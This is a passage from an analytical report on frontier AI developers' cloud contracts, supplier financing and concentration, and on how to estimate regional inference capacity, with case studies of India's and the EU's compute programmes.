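Changing clouds is much easier if the chips stay the same. OpenAI could move work from Azure to Amazon's Nvidia GPUs without rewriting the programs at the core of its models. Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon all offer Nvidia chips. Only Amazon offers Trainium, so a developer that writes its software for Trainium also depends on Amazon's cloud.

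To move a model to a different kind of chip, engineers have to rewrite its kernels, the small programs that tell a chip how to carry out each calculation. They also have to decide how to divide the model among the new chips and check that its answers are as good as before. The work continues after the move because each kind of chip can fail in its own way. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic traced some of Claude's recent poor answers to a fault in the software that translates code for TPUs.

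Anthropic has built a system that assigns work to Trainiums, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and AMD GPUs across several clouds. Forlini reports that it took "years of significant investment", but Anthropic has not published the cost. A rough calculation suggests that time matters more than money for a developer of this size:

years to recover the cost = cost of moving ÷ (yearly compute spending × share saved)

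Suppose moving to another cloud provider takes 200 engineers one year, at $1 million each, and makes $11 billion of yearly computing 10% cheaper. The move costs $200 million and saves $1.1 billion a year, so the company recovers the cost in about ten weeks. A company that spends $50 million a year on computing would need four years to recover the cost at the same 10% saving, even if the move took only 20 engineers. For the larger company, the main drawback is the year the move takes, during which it may be short of chips.

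### Suppliers that invest and lend

Anthropic's prospectus describes in unusual detail how the company's suppliers finance it. The table combines figures from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Forlini, Rijo and Zinner, 2026), all based on the October filing.

| Supplier | Contracts with Anthropic | Further financing available | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | Up to $20 billion | Anthropic's revenue, and terms in other compute agreements |
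| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | Up to $15 billion | Milestones for computing capacity under Amazon's contracts |
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion of equipment leases | Up to $42 billion | Only for rent on that equipment |

These suppliers could therefore finance up to $77 billion, about a fifth of what Anthropic has agreed to pay them. Google's part of that falls by up to $10 billion if it exercised its option to buy shares alongside the public offering.

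These conditions mean that some of the money could be delayed when Anthropic most needs it. If Anthropic misses its revenue targets, Google can defer its financing, but Anthropic must still make its minimum payments to Google. Amazon releases its money in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches the capacity milestones, so a late data centre could delay both the chips and the financing.

Broadcom's loans replace Anthropic's rent payments, and Anthropic never receives cash. Interest is 9% a year, or 13% during what the contract calls a breach period (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic left $1 billion of rent unpaid for five years, it would owe $1 billion × (1 + 0.09 ÷ 4)²⁰, or about $1.56 billion. At 13% it would owe about $1.90 billion.

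A supplier can invest in an AI developer without gaining control of it. Anthropic's supplier-investors mainly hold non-voting shares, and their agreements limit Amazon to 12% of the company and Google to 14.99%, although each can waive its own limit. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic that it could not convert into shares without exceeding 12%. When those loans fall due, Amazon can recover the money by withholding payments it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements.

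OpenAI has similar ties. In *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), it announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia. Amazon's investment equals about 36% of the $138 billion that OpenAI has agreed to spend with Amazon, so it could cover most of OpenAI's payments to Amazon for several years.

### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure of dependence is the largest supplier's share of a developer's compute. It ignores how the rest divides among other suppliers. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to measure how concentrated a market is, takes every supplier into account:

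index = sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a developer with one supplier scores 10,000, and one that divides its spending equally among four scores 2,500. US authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, but that threshold does not suit a single buyer, since even a developer with five equal suppliers would score 2,000.

Anthropic's four largest cloud contracts show why the inputs need checking. Kahn's total of $389.9 billion dates from the October filing, before the Google minimum rose, so subtracting the November minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft from that total leaves $113.7 billion for SpaceX instead of the $120.5 billion maximum.

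| Inputs | Google | Amazon | Microsoft | SpaceX | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed versions, SpaceX by subtraction | 31% | 28% | 12% | 29% | 2,750 |
| October filing throughout | 29% | 28% | 12% | 31% | 2,750 |
| November minimums, SpaceX at $20 billion | 41% | 37% | 15% | 7% | 3,330 |
| Expected payments in 2027 if nobody cancels | 23% | 15% | 9% | 52% | 3,570 |

The mistake barely changes the index, which is equivalent to about 3.6 equal suppliers in both cases, but it changes which supplier appears largest. More seriously, both calculations add SpaceX's maximum to the other companies' minimums. If the agreements ended as early as possible, Anthropic would owe SpaceX roughly $20 billion. Using that figure makes Google the largest supplier and raises the index to 3,330.

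The yearly payments give the opposite ranking. SpaceX receives more than half of the money in 2027, but its hourly prices are so high that it would provide only about a quarter of the computing power under these four contracts.

The index also depends on how suppliers are defined. Adding the Broadcom leases to the October figures lowers it to about 2,230, since Anthropic then has five suppliers. But the leased chips are TPUs, which Google designs. If Google and Broadcom count as one supplier, they provide half of the total value and the index rises to about 3,450. Counting them separately is better for assessing the risk of a contract dispute, and combining them is better for assessing the risk of a fault in TPUs.

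### OpenAI and Anthropic compared

OpenAI files no public accounts, so any calculation of its dependence on a cloud provider relies on announcements and suppliers' filings. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of signed contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic. Both totals use the contracts' face values, some of which are maximums.

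| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Largest supplier's share of signed value | Oracle, 41% | Broadcom, 24% |
| Index for signed value | About 3,200 | About 1,500–1,800 |
| Share the developer can cancel within a year | Not public | About a quarter of its four largest cloud contracts |
| Main chip family at the end of 2025 | Nvidia, nearly all | Trainium, 46% of capacity |
| Main chip family in later deals | Nvidia, about three-quarters of power | TPU, about 47% of value |

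OpenAI's index is calculated from about $300 billion for Oracle, $250 billion for Microsoft, $138 billion for Amazon and $42 billion spread among other suppliers. The range for Anthropic reflects uncertainty about how $114 billion divides among its smaller suppliers. It also assumes that AIStockWire included the Broadcom leases, which is likely because the three cloud minimums plus those leases nearly equal the $441.7 billion of Anthropic contracts that AIStockWire marks as non-cancellable.

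By this measure, OpenAI is about twice as concentrated as Anthropic, but much less concentrated than it was in 2025. About 81% of its cost of revenue that year went to Microsoft, according to capefearadvisors, which alone would give an index of at least 6,560. Some of those payments may have been Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue rather than rent for chips, so OpenAI's computing may have been less concentrated than this figure. Including contracts with no published value, such as TensorWave's, would lower the 2026 figure slightly.

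The SpaceX agreements are the only ones Anthropic can cancel, and SpaceX can cancel them too. By cancelling, Anthropic could avoid about $95 billion to $105 billion of the $389.9 billion, or 24–27%, after deducting the rent it would still owe. AIStockWire lists no non-cancellable contracts for any other buyer, but this is probably because Anthropic had to disclose more.

The chip shares for later deals are the roughest figures in the table. The OpenAI figures combine the 1.9 GW it had at the end of 2025 with 5 GW of planned Nvidia capacity, 2 GW of Trainium and TensorWave's 457 MW of AMD chips. OpenAI's wider agreement with AMD, from October 2025, covers 6 GW, and Nvidia's share would fall below half if OpenAI installed all of it. In the Anthropic figures, all of Google's and Broadcom's contracts count as TPUs, all of Amazon's as Trainiums, and up to $206 billion of other deals as Nvidia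 GPUs.

### Assured supply or exposure to a rival

A long contract with a large cloud company can be a strength for an AI developer. EconoTimes reports that Dario Amodei has said a capacity shortfall could send Anthropic's customers to competitors. A minimum payment gives a developer a claim on chips that others want. A supplier that owns shares in the developer also has a reason to deliver. Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at $238.7 billion at the end of September, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If late deliveries reduced that value by 5%, Amazon would lose about $12 billion, more than Anthropic's average annual minimum payment to it.

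The same contract can expose a developer to a competitor, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop their own models. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these providers could put their own needs first when compute is scarce, and could learn about Anthropic's business from how much capacity it uses.

The two sides also depend on each other unequally. Cape Fear Advisors divides the yearly value of each contract by the supplier's revenue:

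| Supplier | Anthropic's contract as a share of supplier's revenue |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 1.5% |
| Microsoft | 2.1% |
| Alphabet | 4.1% |
| Akamai and Broadcom | 39% each |
| SpaceX | 63% |
| Nscale | About 2,300% |

Google could lose Anthropic's payments without much harm to its total revenue, while Nscale's growth depends on them. The smaller suppliers have more reason to keep Anthropic satisfied but less money to finish their data centres. Akamai's filings list an $11.6 billion contract with Anthropic that is not in Anthropic's prospectus, so an analyst who read only the prospectus would miss a supplier.

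Evidence from 2025 favours the more reassuring view. Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon and Google that year, and Epoch AI estimates that its compute grew nearly sixfold. In the third quarter of 2026, however, about half of Anthropic's compute bill went on expensive short-term capacity because its long-term suppliers had not provided enough. Demand may simply have grown faster than anyone could build capacity. Favouritism would be much better supported if a supplier's own AI division kept receiving chips on schedule while Anthropic's arrived late.

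### Competition inquiries and switching rules

Competition authorities have focused on the risks. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had gained shares of revenue, some exclusive rights and access to sensitive information, and that the developers had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. The staff warned that these terms could make it harder for developers to switch clouds and limit other companies' access to chips. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law, and the study imposed no new duties. It also predates nearly all the contracts in these calculations.

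The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided in March 2025 that Microsoft influenced OpenAI but did not control it, so it could not review the partnership as a merger. In July the authority completed a separate inquiry into cloud services. The inquiry group found that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30–40% of UK spending on cloud infrastructure and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. It attributed the low switching rate partly to technical barriers and fees for moving data out. The group imposed no remedies but recommended that the authority investigate both companies under new powers to set binding rules for individual firms.

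Since September 2025, the European Union's Data Act has required cloud providers to help customers switch, with a notice period of no more than two months. Until January 2027, providers may charge customers only what the switch costs the provider. After that, the act bans all switching charges, including fees for moving data out.

These rules would do little to help a frontier developer. They protect customers in the EU, while most of the contracts described here are between American companies for American data centres. Data transfer fees are also small compared with these contracts. Moving 100 petabytes at $0.05 a gigabyte would cost $5 million, while Anthropic has promised Google an average of $16.5 billion a year. The Data Act does not ban penalties for ending a contract early, so a European developer with a similar take-or-pay contract could still owe a large sum after leaving.

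## Measuring a region's inference capacity

A European customer that uses the Data Act to leave its cloud provider still needs accelerators to move to, and some customers need them to be in Europe. Domestic inference capacity is how much inference the accelerators located in a country or region can perform. To estimate it, an analyst must work out how many chips are there and then how many requests they could answer.

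### Location, ownership and legal control

A country's compute can mean the chips on its territory, the chips its companies own, or the chips its laws control. The DayOne Nusajaya data centre in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, shows how far these can differ. With 473 MW of IT power, it was among the five largest sites that Epoch AI tracked in late 2026. It could power about 330,000 H100 equivalents if it holds H100s, or 570,000 if it holds GB200s.

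The chips are in Malaysia, but DayOne is headquartered in Singapore, and a company that runs a data centre often doesn't own the chips inside. If an American cloud company rents space there and installs its own Nvidia GPUs, they count as Malaysian on a map of data centres and as American on a list of chip owners. Epoch AI calculates the five American hyperscalers' 71% share of AI compute from ownership, so it includes any chips they keep abroad.

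Several governments could claim authority over the same site. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the territorial principle, under which Malaysia can regulate what happens on its soil, from the nationality principle, under which the United States can regulate an American company wherever it operates. Both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to hand over data stored abroad.

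Export rules add a third kind of control, which depends on the chip and its buyer. In 2023 the United States extended its licence requirement for advanced AI chips to companies headquartered in China, even when the chips were going to a third country. DayOne's tenant is American, but a Chinese tenant could have trouble getting new Nvidia chips for the same building.

Richardson and colleagues also measured how often data centres are operated by companies from outside the host country. They collected data on 775 projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion, including some that were only planned. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the investment value. Projects operated by companies from the host country accounted for 11% of the value, and the researchers could not identify an operator for 36%. Excluding the projects with no identified operator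 raises the American share of the value to 75%. Investment is a rough proxy for computing power, and the search ended in 2024, before many of the largest projects began.

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) also considers the nationality of the company that designs the chips. By that test, almost every country depends on the United States, because Nvidia designs most of the world's accelerators.

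### Counting cloud regions

The most systematic comparison of countries counts cloud regions, clusters of data centres from which a cloud company offers services. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, checked the websites and customer menus of six large American and Chinese providers in October 2023. They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Customers could rent GPUs in 101 of those regions, across 30 countries.

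The researchers then sorted countries by their best chips. "Compute North" countries had GPUs suitable for training, such as the A100 or H100. "Compute South" countries had only older chips, better suited to inference, and "Compute Desert" countries had no GPU regions.

In 2025 the team repeated the count with three European providers added. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they found 132 regions with accelerators in 33 countries, including 26 in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. American companies ran 87 of the 132, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6, according to The Decoder. American companies therefore ran at least 61 of the 106 regions outside the United States, and European companies ran at most 6 of the 27 in the EU.

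This method's weakness is that it counts every region equally, whether the region has a few hundred accelerators or 100,000. In the 2023 data, China had more GPU regions than the United States, 27 to 22, but most of China's offered only the V100, a chip from 2017. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, including three from large cloud companies, to find out how many GPUs each region had, but none would give a number. The companies treat this information as highly confidential.

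The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has since automated the count. Its software queries the providers' systems for availability zones, the smaller units that make up a region, and gives each zone a tier based on its most capable chip. This makes the data more detailed and easier to update, but it still doesn't show how many chips each zone has. The top tier also groups chips as different as the A100 and the B200, which does about seven times as much 8-bit arithmetic.

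Region counts are also incomplete. OECD's *The geography of AI compute* explains that the nine providers in the 2025 method account for over 70% of global spending on public cloud services, but many of the largest AI sites are not public cloud regions. Colossus 2 is missing, and so is Oracle's Abilene site, because the OECD has not yet added Oracle or CoreWeave. A region count is therefore best for finding out whether a customer can rent an accelerator in a country at all.

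### Lists of supercomputers

The Top500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers is a poor guide to AI capacity for two reasons. Owners submit their own results, and cloud companies have little incentive to take valuable machines out of service to run the test. The test also measures 64-bit arithmetic, while AI models mostly use 16 bits or fewer. Japan's Fugaku and Microsoft's Eagle have similar Top500 scores, but Eagle is nearly seven times faster at 8-bit arithmetic because it has GPUs and Fugaku does not (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025).

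Pilz and colleagues built a dataset of AI supercomputers from company announcements, news articles and the Top500 entries that contain AI chips. In March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the dataset and China had about 15%. The American systems totaled 850,000 H100 equivalents, the Chinese systems 110,000 and the EU systems 50,000.

The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so the true totals were probably five to ten times as large. The country shares are more reliable than the totals, but only if the missing systems are distributed across countries in the same way as the known ones. They may not be, because governments publish more about their systems than companies do, which would make a country with mostly public systems look larger than it is.

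The dataset also leaves out any system with less than 1% of the leading system's performance. When Colossus led with 200,000 H100e, this cutoff excluded anything below about 2,000 H100e. The cutoff is reasonable for a study of training, but many smaller systems could run a finished model well.

### Inventories of data centres

An inventory measures a region's capacity by adding up the capacity of its data centers. Epoch AI's inventory covers 46% of the world's running AI capacity, but it can't be used directly to calculate national shares. Epoch AI includes smaller sites outside the United States than inside it to make the coverage more balanced, but most of the sites are still American.

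*AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, published November 2026) provides a broader inventory. It identifies 9,946 data centres of all kinds from public records, but only 181 candidate sites had specific evidence of AI use. The researchers trained a statistical model on the known AI sites to find others with similar power, cooling and rack density. They left the rest unclassified instead of assuming they had no AI chips.

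This method gives 13.8 GW of AI capacity in 2024, of which 9.2 GW (67%) was in the United States. The global figure is plausible because Epoch AI's estimates imply that about 8 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2024, and running them all would have taken at least 11.6 GW of IT power. But some sites in the inventory may use much of their electricity for ordinary computing, and the researchers measure power rather than chips.

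The choice of unit matters most when countries use different hardware. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which builds on the AI 2027 forecast, puts China's share of world AI compute at 11.5% when measured in gigawatts but about 5% in H100e, because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work.

| Method | What it counts | Coverage | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud regions, 2023 | 101 regions with GPUs | Six providers | 22% |
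| Cloud regions, 2025 | 132 regions with accelerators | Nine providers, about 70% of the market | 20% |
| AI supercomputers, March 2025 | Peak 16-bit performance | 10–20% of capacity | 75% |
| AI data centres, 2024 | 13.8 GW of power | Identified sites only | 67% |

The American share is more than three times as high in the last two rows as in the first two. American sites are much larger than average, so a method that ignores size greatly understates the American share.

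Rankings that combine such data carelessly can be very inaccurate. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* lists 5.1 million H100e for South Korea. Voronoi lists 39.6 million for the United States and over 23 million for the United Arab Emirates in what appears to be the same ranking. Together, those two countries would have had three times as much compute as the whole world had bought by the end of 2025. The ranking also lists only 188,000 chips for the Emirates, so each chip would have to equal more than 120 H100s. The compute figures probably include planned sites, while the chip counts do not. Dividing a country's H100e by its number of chips is a quick way to catch this kind of error.

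### An estimate for Europe

Europe 2031 estimates that Europe has roughly 5% of the world's AI compute, based on its own list of sites of at least 10 MW. That is about 800,000 of the 16 million H100e that were probably running at the end of 2025.

The supercomputer dataset leads to a similar estimate. Multiplying the EU's 50,000 H100e by five to ten gives 250,000 to 500,000 in March 2025. If capacity then grew 2.5-fold a year, the EU had 500,000 to 1 million by the end of 2025. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because Europe 2031 drew on an Epoch AI database that includes the supercomputer data. "Europe" also includes Norway and the UK, which the EU figure leaves out.

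### Why inference needs its own measure

Epoch AI bases H100e on 8-bit arithmetic because most frontier training runs use it, but notes that inference is more likely to use 4-bit numbers. H100e also leaves out memory, which causes a larger error, as a comparison of the equally rated H100 and H200 shows.

A model with 70 billion weights stored at 8 bits each fills 70 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so 10 GB is left for conversations in progress. If each conversation needs 1.3 GB for the text already processed, the chip can handle seven at a time. An H200, with 141 GB, can handle 54.

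To write one more token in every conversation, the chip has to read the weights and all the stored text from memory:

tokens per second = conversations × memory speed ÷ data read per step

The H100 reads about 79 GB per step at 3,350 GB a second, so it can run 42 steps and generate about 300 tokens a second in total. The H200 reads about 140 GB per step at 4,800 GB a second and generates about 1,850 tokens a second, about six times as many. In practice, operators narrow this gap by splitting a model across several linked chips, so that each chip holds fewer weights.

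The same calculation shows that a chip produces fewer tokens in total when it serves each user faster. A single user on an H200 would get about 67 tokens a second. With 54 users, each would get 34, but the chip's total output would be 27 times higher. A region that needs quick answers, for voice assistants for example, will get fewer tokens from the same chips.

Model size also determines which chips are useful. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, has 671 billion weights. At 8 bits each, they take up 671 GB, more than the 640 GB of GPU memory in a standard server with eight H100s. A country could have thousands of GPUs in small, separate groups and still be unable to run the largest models well.

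Utilisation, the share of its full output that a fleet delivers, lowers the total further. Demand peaks during working hours, and operators keep some chips in reserve. Research and training also use the same chips, and account for about half or more of the compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### From chips to tokens and users

A simple formula combines most of these factors:

tokens per day = H100e × tokens per second per H100e × utilisation × 86,400 seconds

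Suppose a country has 10,000 H100e for inference, each able to generate 1,000 tokens a second, and utilisation is 40%. The fleet generates about 346 billion tokens a day, or about 17,000 for each of 20 million workers.

The assumed throughput of 1,000 can be tested against figures DeepSeek published for one day of its service in February 2025. DeepSeek used an average of 1,814 H800s, an export version of the H100 with the same 8-bit speed, to generate 168 billion tokens that day. That is about 1,070 tokens a second per GPU, including the GPUs that only processed users' prompts.

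DeepSeek's utilisation was much higher than 40%. It used 2,224 GPUs at its busiest time and 82% of that number on average. A fleet of 10,000 GPUs that performed equally well would generate 755 billion tokens a day. This is close to a best case, because DeepSeek was running its own models on one large pool of chips, while a country's chips belong to many companies that run many different models.

In Epoch AI's November 2026 index, agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. Inference capacity per H100e therefore rose about 1.8-fold, mainly because newer chips have more and faster memory. Applying that increase to DeepSeek's result raises it to 1.34 trillion tokens a day for a fleet of newer chips.

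How many people this capacity can serve depends on how they use AI. The table uses two illustrative assumptions. A light chat user gets ten 400-token answers a day, or 4,000 tokens. A heavy agent user runs an agent that writes 50 tokens a second for four hours a day, or 720,000 tokens.

| Basis for 10,000 H100e | Tokens per day | Per worker | Light chat users | Heavy agent users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
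| 1,000 tokens a second, 40% utilisation | 346 billion | 17,000 | 86 million | 480,000 |
| DeepSeek's results, February 2025 | 755 billion | 38,000 | 189 million | 1.0 million |
| The same, with newer chips | 1.34 trillion | 67,000 | 334 million | 1.9 million |

The assumed type of user matters far more than the assumed throughput. Capacity is four times as high in the last row as in the first, but a heavy agent user needs 180 times as much capacity as a light chat user. In the first row, the fleet could give all 20 million workers four times what light chat requires, but could support heavy agent use for only 2.4% of them.

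Even this probably overstates the number of agent users, because agents read much more than they write. DeepSeek's service read 3.6 tokens for each one it wrote, and its figures imply that reading a token took about a fifth as much GPU time as writing one. If agents read 30 tokens for each one they write, the 1.0 million in the second row falls to about 260,000. The real drop may be smaller, since agents often reread the same text and the system can store and reuse its earlier work.

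A country's own users may also get only part of the capacity. If training uses half of the 10,000 H100e and foreign customers use half of the rest, each worker's share falls from 17,000 tokens a day to about 4,300, barely enough for light chat.

The same method gives a rough estimate for Europe. Its 800,000 H100e could generate about 28 trillion tokens a day at 1,000 tokens a second each and 40% utilisation, or about 110,000 for each of roughly 250 million workers. If a quarter of that went to inference for Europeans, each worker would have about 28,000 tokens a day, which is plenty for chat but only 4% of what a heavy agent user needs.

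### When local capacity matters

Some customers must keep their data in a particular place, and AI providers offer different settings for this. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic's own service lets customers choose between processing in the United States and processing anywhere, so a European business that needs Claude to run in Europe would have to use a cloud company's regional version. OpenAI lets eligible customers set a region for each project, and Google offers regional processing with extra controls over the network and encryption keys.

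Some rules restrict who owns a data centre as well as where it is. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act has four tiers of sovereignty, each with its own standards for European ownership and location, according to Tech Policy Press. The act is meant to exclude non-European cloud companies from the most sensitive work, so an American company's data centre in Frankfurt might not qualify. An estimate of Europe's capacity for this work would therefore include only chips run by qualifying operators. At most 6 of the EU's 27 accelerator regions in the 2025 census had European operators, although that census missed many smaller local clouds.

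Response time is a weak reason for local capacity, except for uses such as live speech or controlling a machine, where short delays matter. A signal in optical fibre takes at least 65 milliseconds to travel from Frankfurt to Virginia and back. This adds less than 1% to the ten seconds it takes to write a 500-token answer at 50 tokens a second, which matters little for drafting, coding or analysing documents overnight.

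The strongest reason for a region to have its own chips is the risk of losing foreign access. Europe 2031 argues that foreign companies and governments would hesitate to cut off a continent that already has a large share of the world's compute. But local chips help only if someone can keep running them. An American operator might have to obey an American order to stop, and a European operator would still need a model, either an open-weight one or one whose developer allows local use. Stanford HAI surveyed the "sovereign" services that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell and found that these services increase local control but often shift dependence instead of removing it.

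Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, suggest measuring a country's independence as its sovereign computing power divided by all the computing power available to it. This ratio should be reported alongside the total, because a country with 1,000 H100e of its own and no foreign access would score 100%, while one with 100,000 of its own and 400,000 abroad would score only 20%. Clancy and Naugle also note that data centres can be military targets, citing Iranian drone attacks. Putting all of a country's capacity in a few local sites could therefore make it less secure.

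For most other work, imported inference serves just as well, as long as customers can switch if one supplier fails. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which countries spread their purchases among several suppliers and partners and insist on technical standards that make switching easier. This costs much less than full independence, but it gives little protection if all the suppliers come from one country and its government restricts access.

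A country could also import most of its inference and keep a local reserve. At 1,000 tokens a second and 40% utilisation, light chat for 20 million workers would need about 2,300 H100e. With GB200s, that capacity would use about 2 MW of IT power and cost roughly $70 million at Epoch AI's average of $38 billion per gigawatt. Heavy agent use for the same workers would need about 417,000 H100e, 340 MW and $13 billion.

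## How regions are adding inference capacity

A government that wants more AI chips in its country can subsidise private owners, share the cost of new data centres, invite foreign companies to build, or use domestically made chips. India, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and China each rely mainly on one of these approaches. Their headline figures are hard to compare because India announces the number of GPUs, the EU the amount of funding in euros, and the UAE the power capacity in gigawatts.

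The table compares regional capacity by stage. Announced capacity is what a government or company says it will build. Funded capacity has money committed to it, and contracted capacity is what a supplier has agreed to provide. Installed capacity has finished buildings or chips in place, and capacity in use is running customers' work.

| | India | EU | UAE | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | Over 38,000 GPUs, plus 10,000 in the next round (October 2026) | Up to 7 gigafactories, at least 700,000 chips (July 2026) | 5 GW campus (May 2025) | No comparable target |
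| Funded | 103.7 billion rupees for the whole AI programme (March 2024) | About €1 billion of €30 billion (July 2026) | No firm public total | Mostly company spending |
| Contracted | Over 38,000 GPUs (August 2026) | No gigafactories | 1 GW first phase (May 2025) | Reported orders for over 2 million H200s |
| Installed | Some or all of the 38,000 | Public supercomputers (November 2026) | Buildings for 200 MW (December 2026) | Just over 1 million H100e sold (end of 2025) |
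| In use | 9.3 million GPU-hours approved for 237 projects (August 2026) | Public supercomputers | Nothing yet at the campus | Probably most chips sold |
| Owner | Private cloud companies | Public bodies, later with private investors | G42 and US partners | Chinese companies |
| Chip supplier | Mainly Nvidia | US companies | Mainly Nvidia | Huawei and Nvidia |
| Intended users | Indian startups and researchers | European companies and researchers | US companies and G42's customers | Chinese companies |

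### India: subsidised access to private GPUs

Private companies own nearly all the chips in the IndiaAI Mission, and the Indian government pays part of the cost when Indian startups and researchers rent them. The cabinet approved the mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.1 billion). Sahdev (2026), in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*, puts the mission's total at more than 38,000 GPUs and cites an analysis in which compute subsidies take over 40% of the budget.

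Cloud companies bid for a place in the programme. According to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), the lowest bids over the first three rounds averaged about 115 rupees per GPU-hour, and about 140 rupees for an H100. At roughly 90 rupees to the dollar, the H100 bid is about $1.55 an hour, while specialist clouds were getting $2.74 in October 2026. Indian users pay less than the bid price, about 65 rupees ($0.70) an hour for an average GPU.

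The 38,000 figure counts GPUs that suppliers have agreed to provide, some of which may not be installed. In the first round, the government approved 10 companies to supply 18,693 GPUs, including 12,896 H100s and 1,480 H200s. If the average GPU matches an H100, the programme totals about 38,000 H100e, or 0.2% of the compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025. At the previous section's rates, that would cover light chat for about 330 million people or heavy agent use for 1.8 million. The chips need only about 55 MW of IT power, so electricity is not the main limit.

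The main limit in India is demand. By August 2026 the government had approved 9.3 million subsidised GPU-hours for 237 projects (ANI, 2026, *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*). Running all year, 38,000 GPUs would provide 333 million hours, so the approved hours are less than 3% of one year's capacity. This total seems to leave out the companies that India is paying to build large models, so actual use is higher. In 2025 the government awarded one of them, Sarvam, 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million GPU-hours. Adding Sarvam's hours brings the total to only about 8% of a year's capacity.

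In October, a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government therefore plans to encourage suppliers to sell capacity to customers anywhere in the world at commercial rates. The chips would still appear in India on a map, but foreign companies could be using many of them.

For the next 10,000 GPUs, the government plans to buy five years of GPU time itself and pass it on to users as they apply. This moves the risk of weak demand from the suppliers to the state. Five years of 10,000 GPUs is 438 million GPU-hours, which would cost about 50 billion rupees at the average bid of 115 rupees. If users took every hour at 65 rupees, the government would get back 28 billion rupees and lose 22 billion. If they took only half the hours, it would lose 36 billion, about a third of the mission's budget.

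Sahdev argues that India is subsidising the wrong thing, because computing gets cheaper without government help while data in Indian languages has to be deliberately collected. Recent prices weaken the claim about computing, since an H100 cost more to rent in October 2026 than in 2024. But the low uptake supports the conclusion, because more GPUs will not help developers who lack data or customers. The government still plans to add capacity, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said in July (Times of Oman, *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*, 2026).

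### The European Union: public money for shared sites

The EU already has a network of 19 "AI factories", which give companies and researchers access to public supercomputers. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia GPUs. EuroHPC JU, the body that runs the EU's shared supercomputers, reports in *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (November 2026) that JUPITER ranks fifth in the world on the Top500 list. It also lists a new entry, LISA, an upgrade to Italy's Leonardo, and expects another very large machine, Alice Recoque, in 2027.

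JUPITER has about 24,000 H100e, or 2–5% of the 500,000 to 1 million H100e that the EU probably had at the end of 2025. Private companies own most of the rest. Public machines such as JUPITER matter more for users who could not otherwise afford such chips than for the region's total capacity.

The gigafactories are meant to be much larger. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, reports that each would have at least 100,000 advanced chips and that the EU opened the bidding on 30 July 2026. The EU and its member states would provide about €10 billion and private investors €20 billion, but governments have so far committed only about €1 billion. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* adds that the EU raised the number of sites to seven after strong interest from bidders.

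Even the planned €30 billion looks too little for seven sites. A site with 100,000 GB200s would need about 209 MW of IT power, so seven would need 1.46 GW, about what Anthropic alone had at the end of 2025. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, the seven sites would cost about $56 billion. €30 billion is roughly $35 billion, enough for just over four. Bidders could make up the difference by using cheaper chips, building in stages or raising more private money.

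The European Commission's comparisons also depend on the type of chip. Stan reports that each gigafactory would be about four times as powerful as the EU's largest data centres today. That matches the ratio of chips, with 100,000 in a gigafactory and 24,000 in JUPITER. But if a gigafactory used GB200s, it would have about ten times JUPITER's computing power.

Together, the seven gigafactories would more than double the EU's AI compute, according to the same article. Equipped with GB200s, they would add about 1.8 million H100e, which is enough to support the claim if they opened today. But if the EU's capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will reach 3 million to 6 million H100e by the end of 2027 without them, and they would then add only about 30–60%.

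Money is the most immediate limit on the EU's seven planned sites, none of which has been built. The European Commission first planned to open the bidding in late 2025. Even with funding, developers will need grid connections, which can take years. They will also depend on US chip designers, since Europe's JUPITER supercomputer uses Nvidia chips and Alice Recoque will use AMD's.

### The United Arab Emirates: large campuses and US permission

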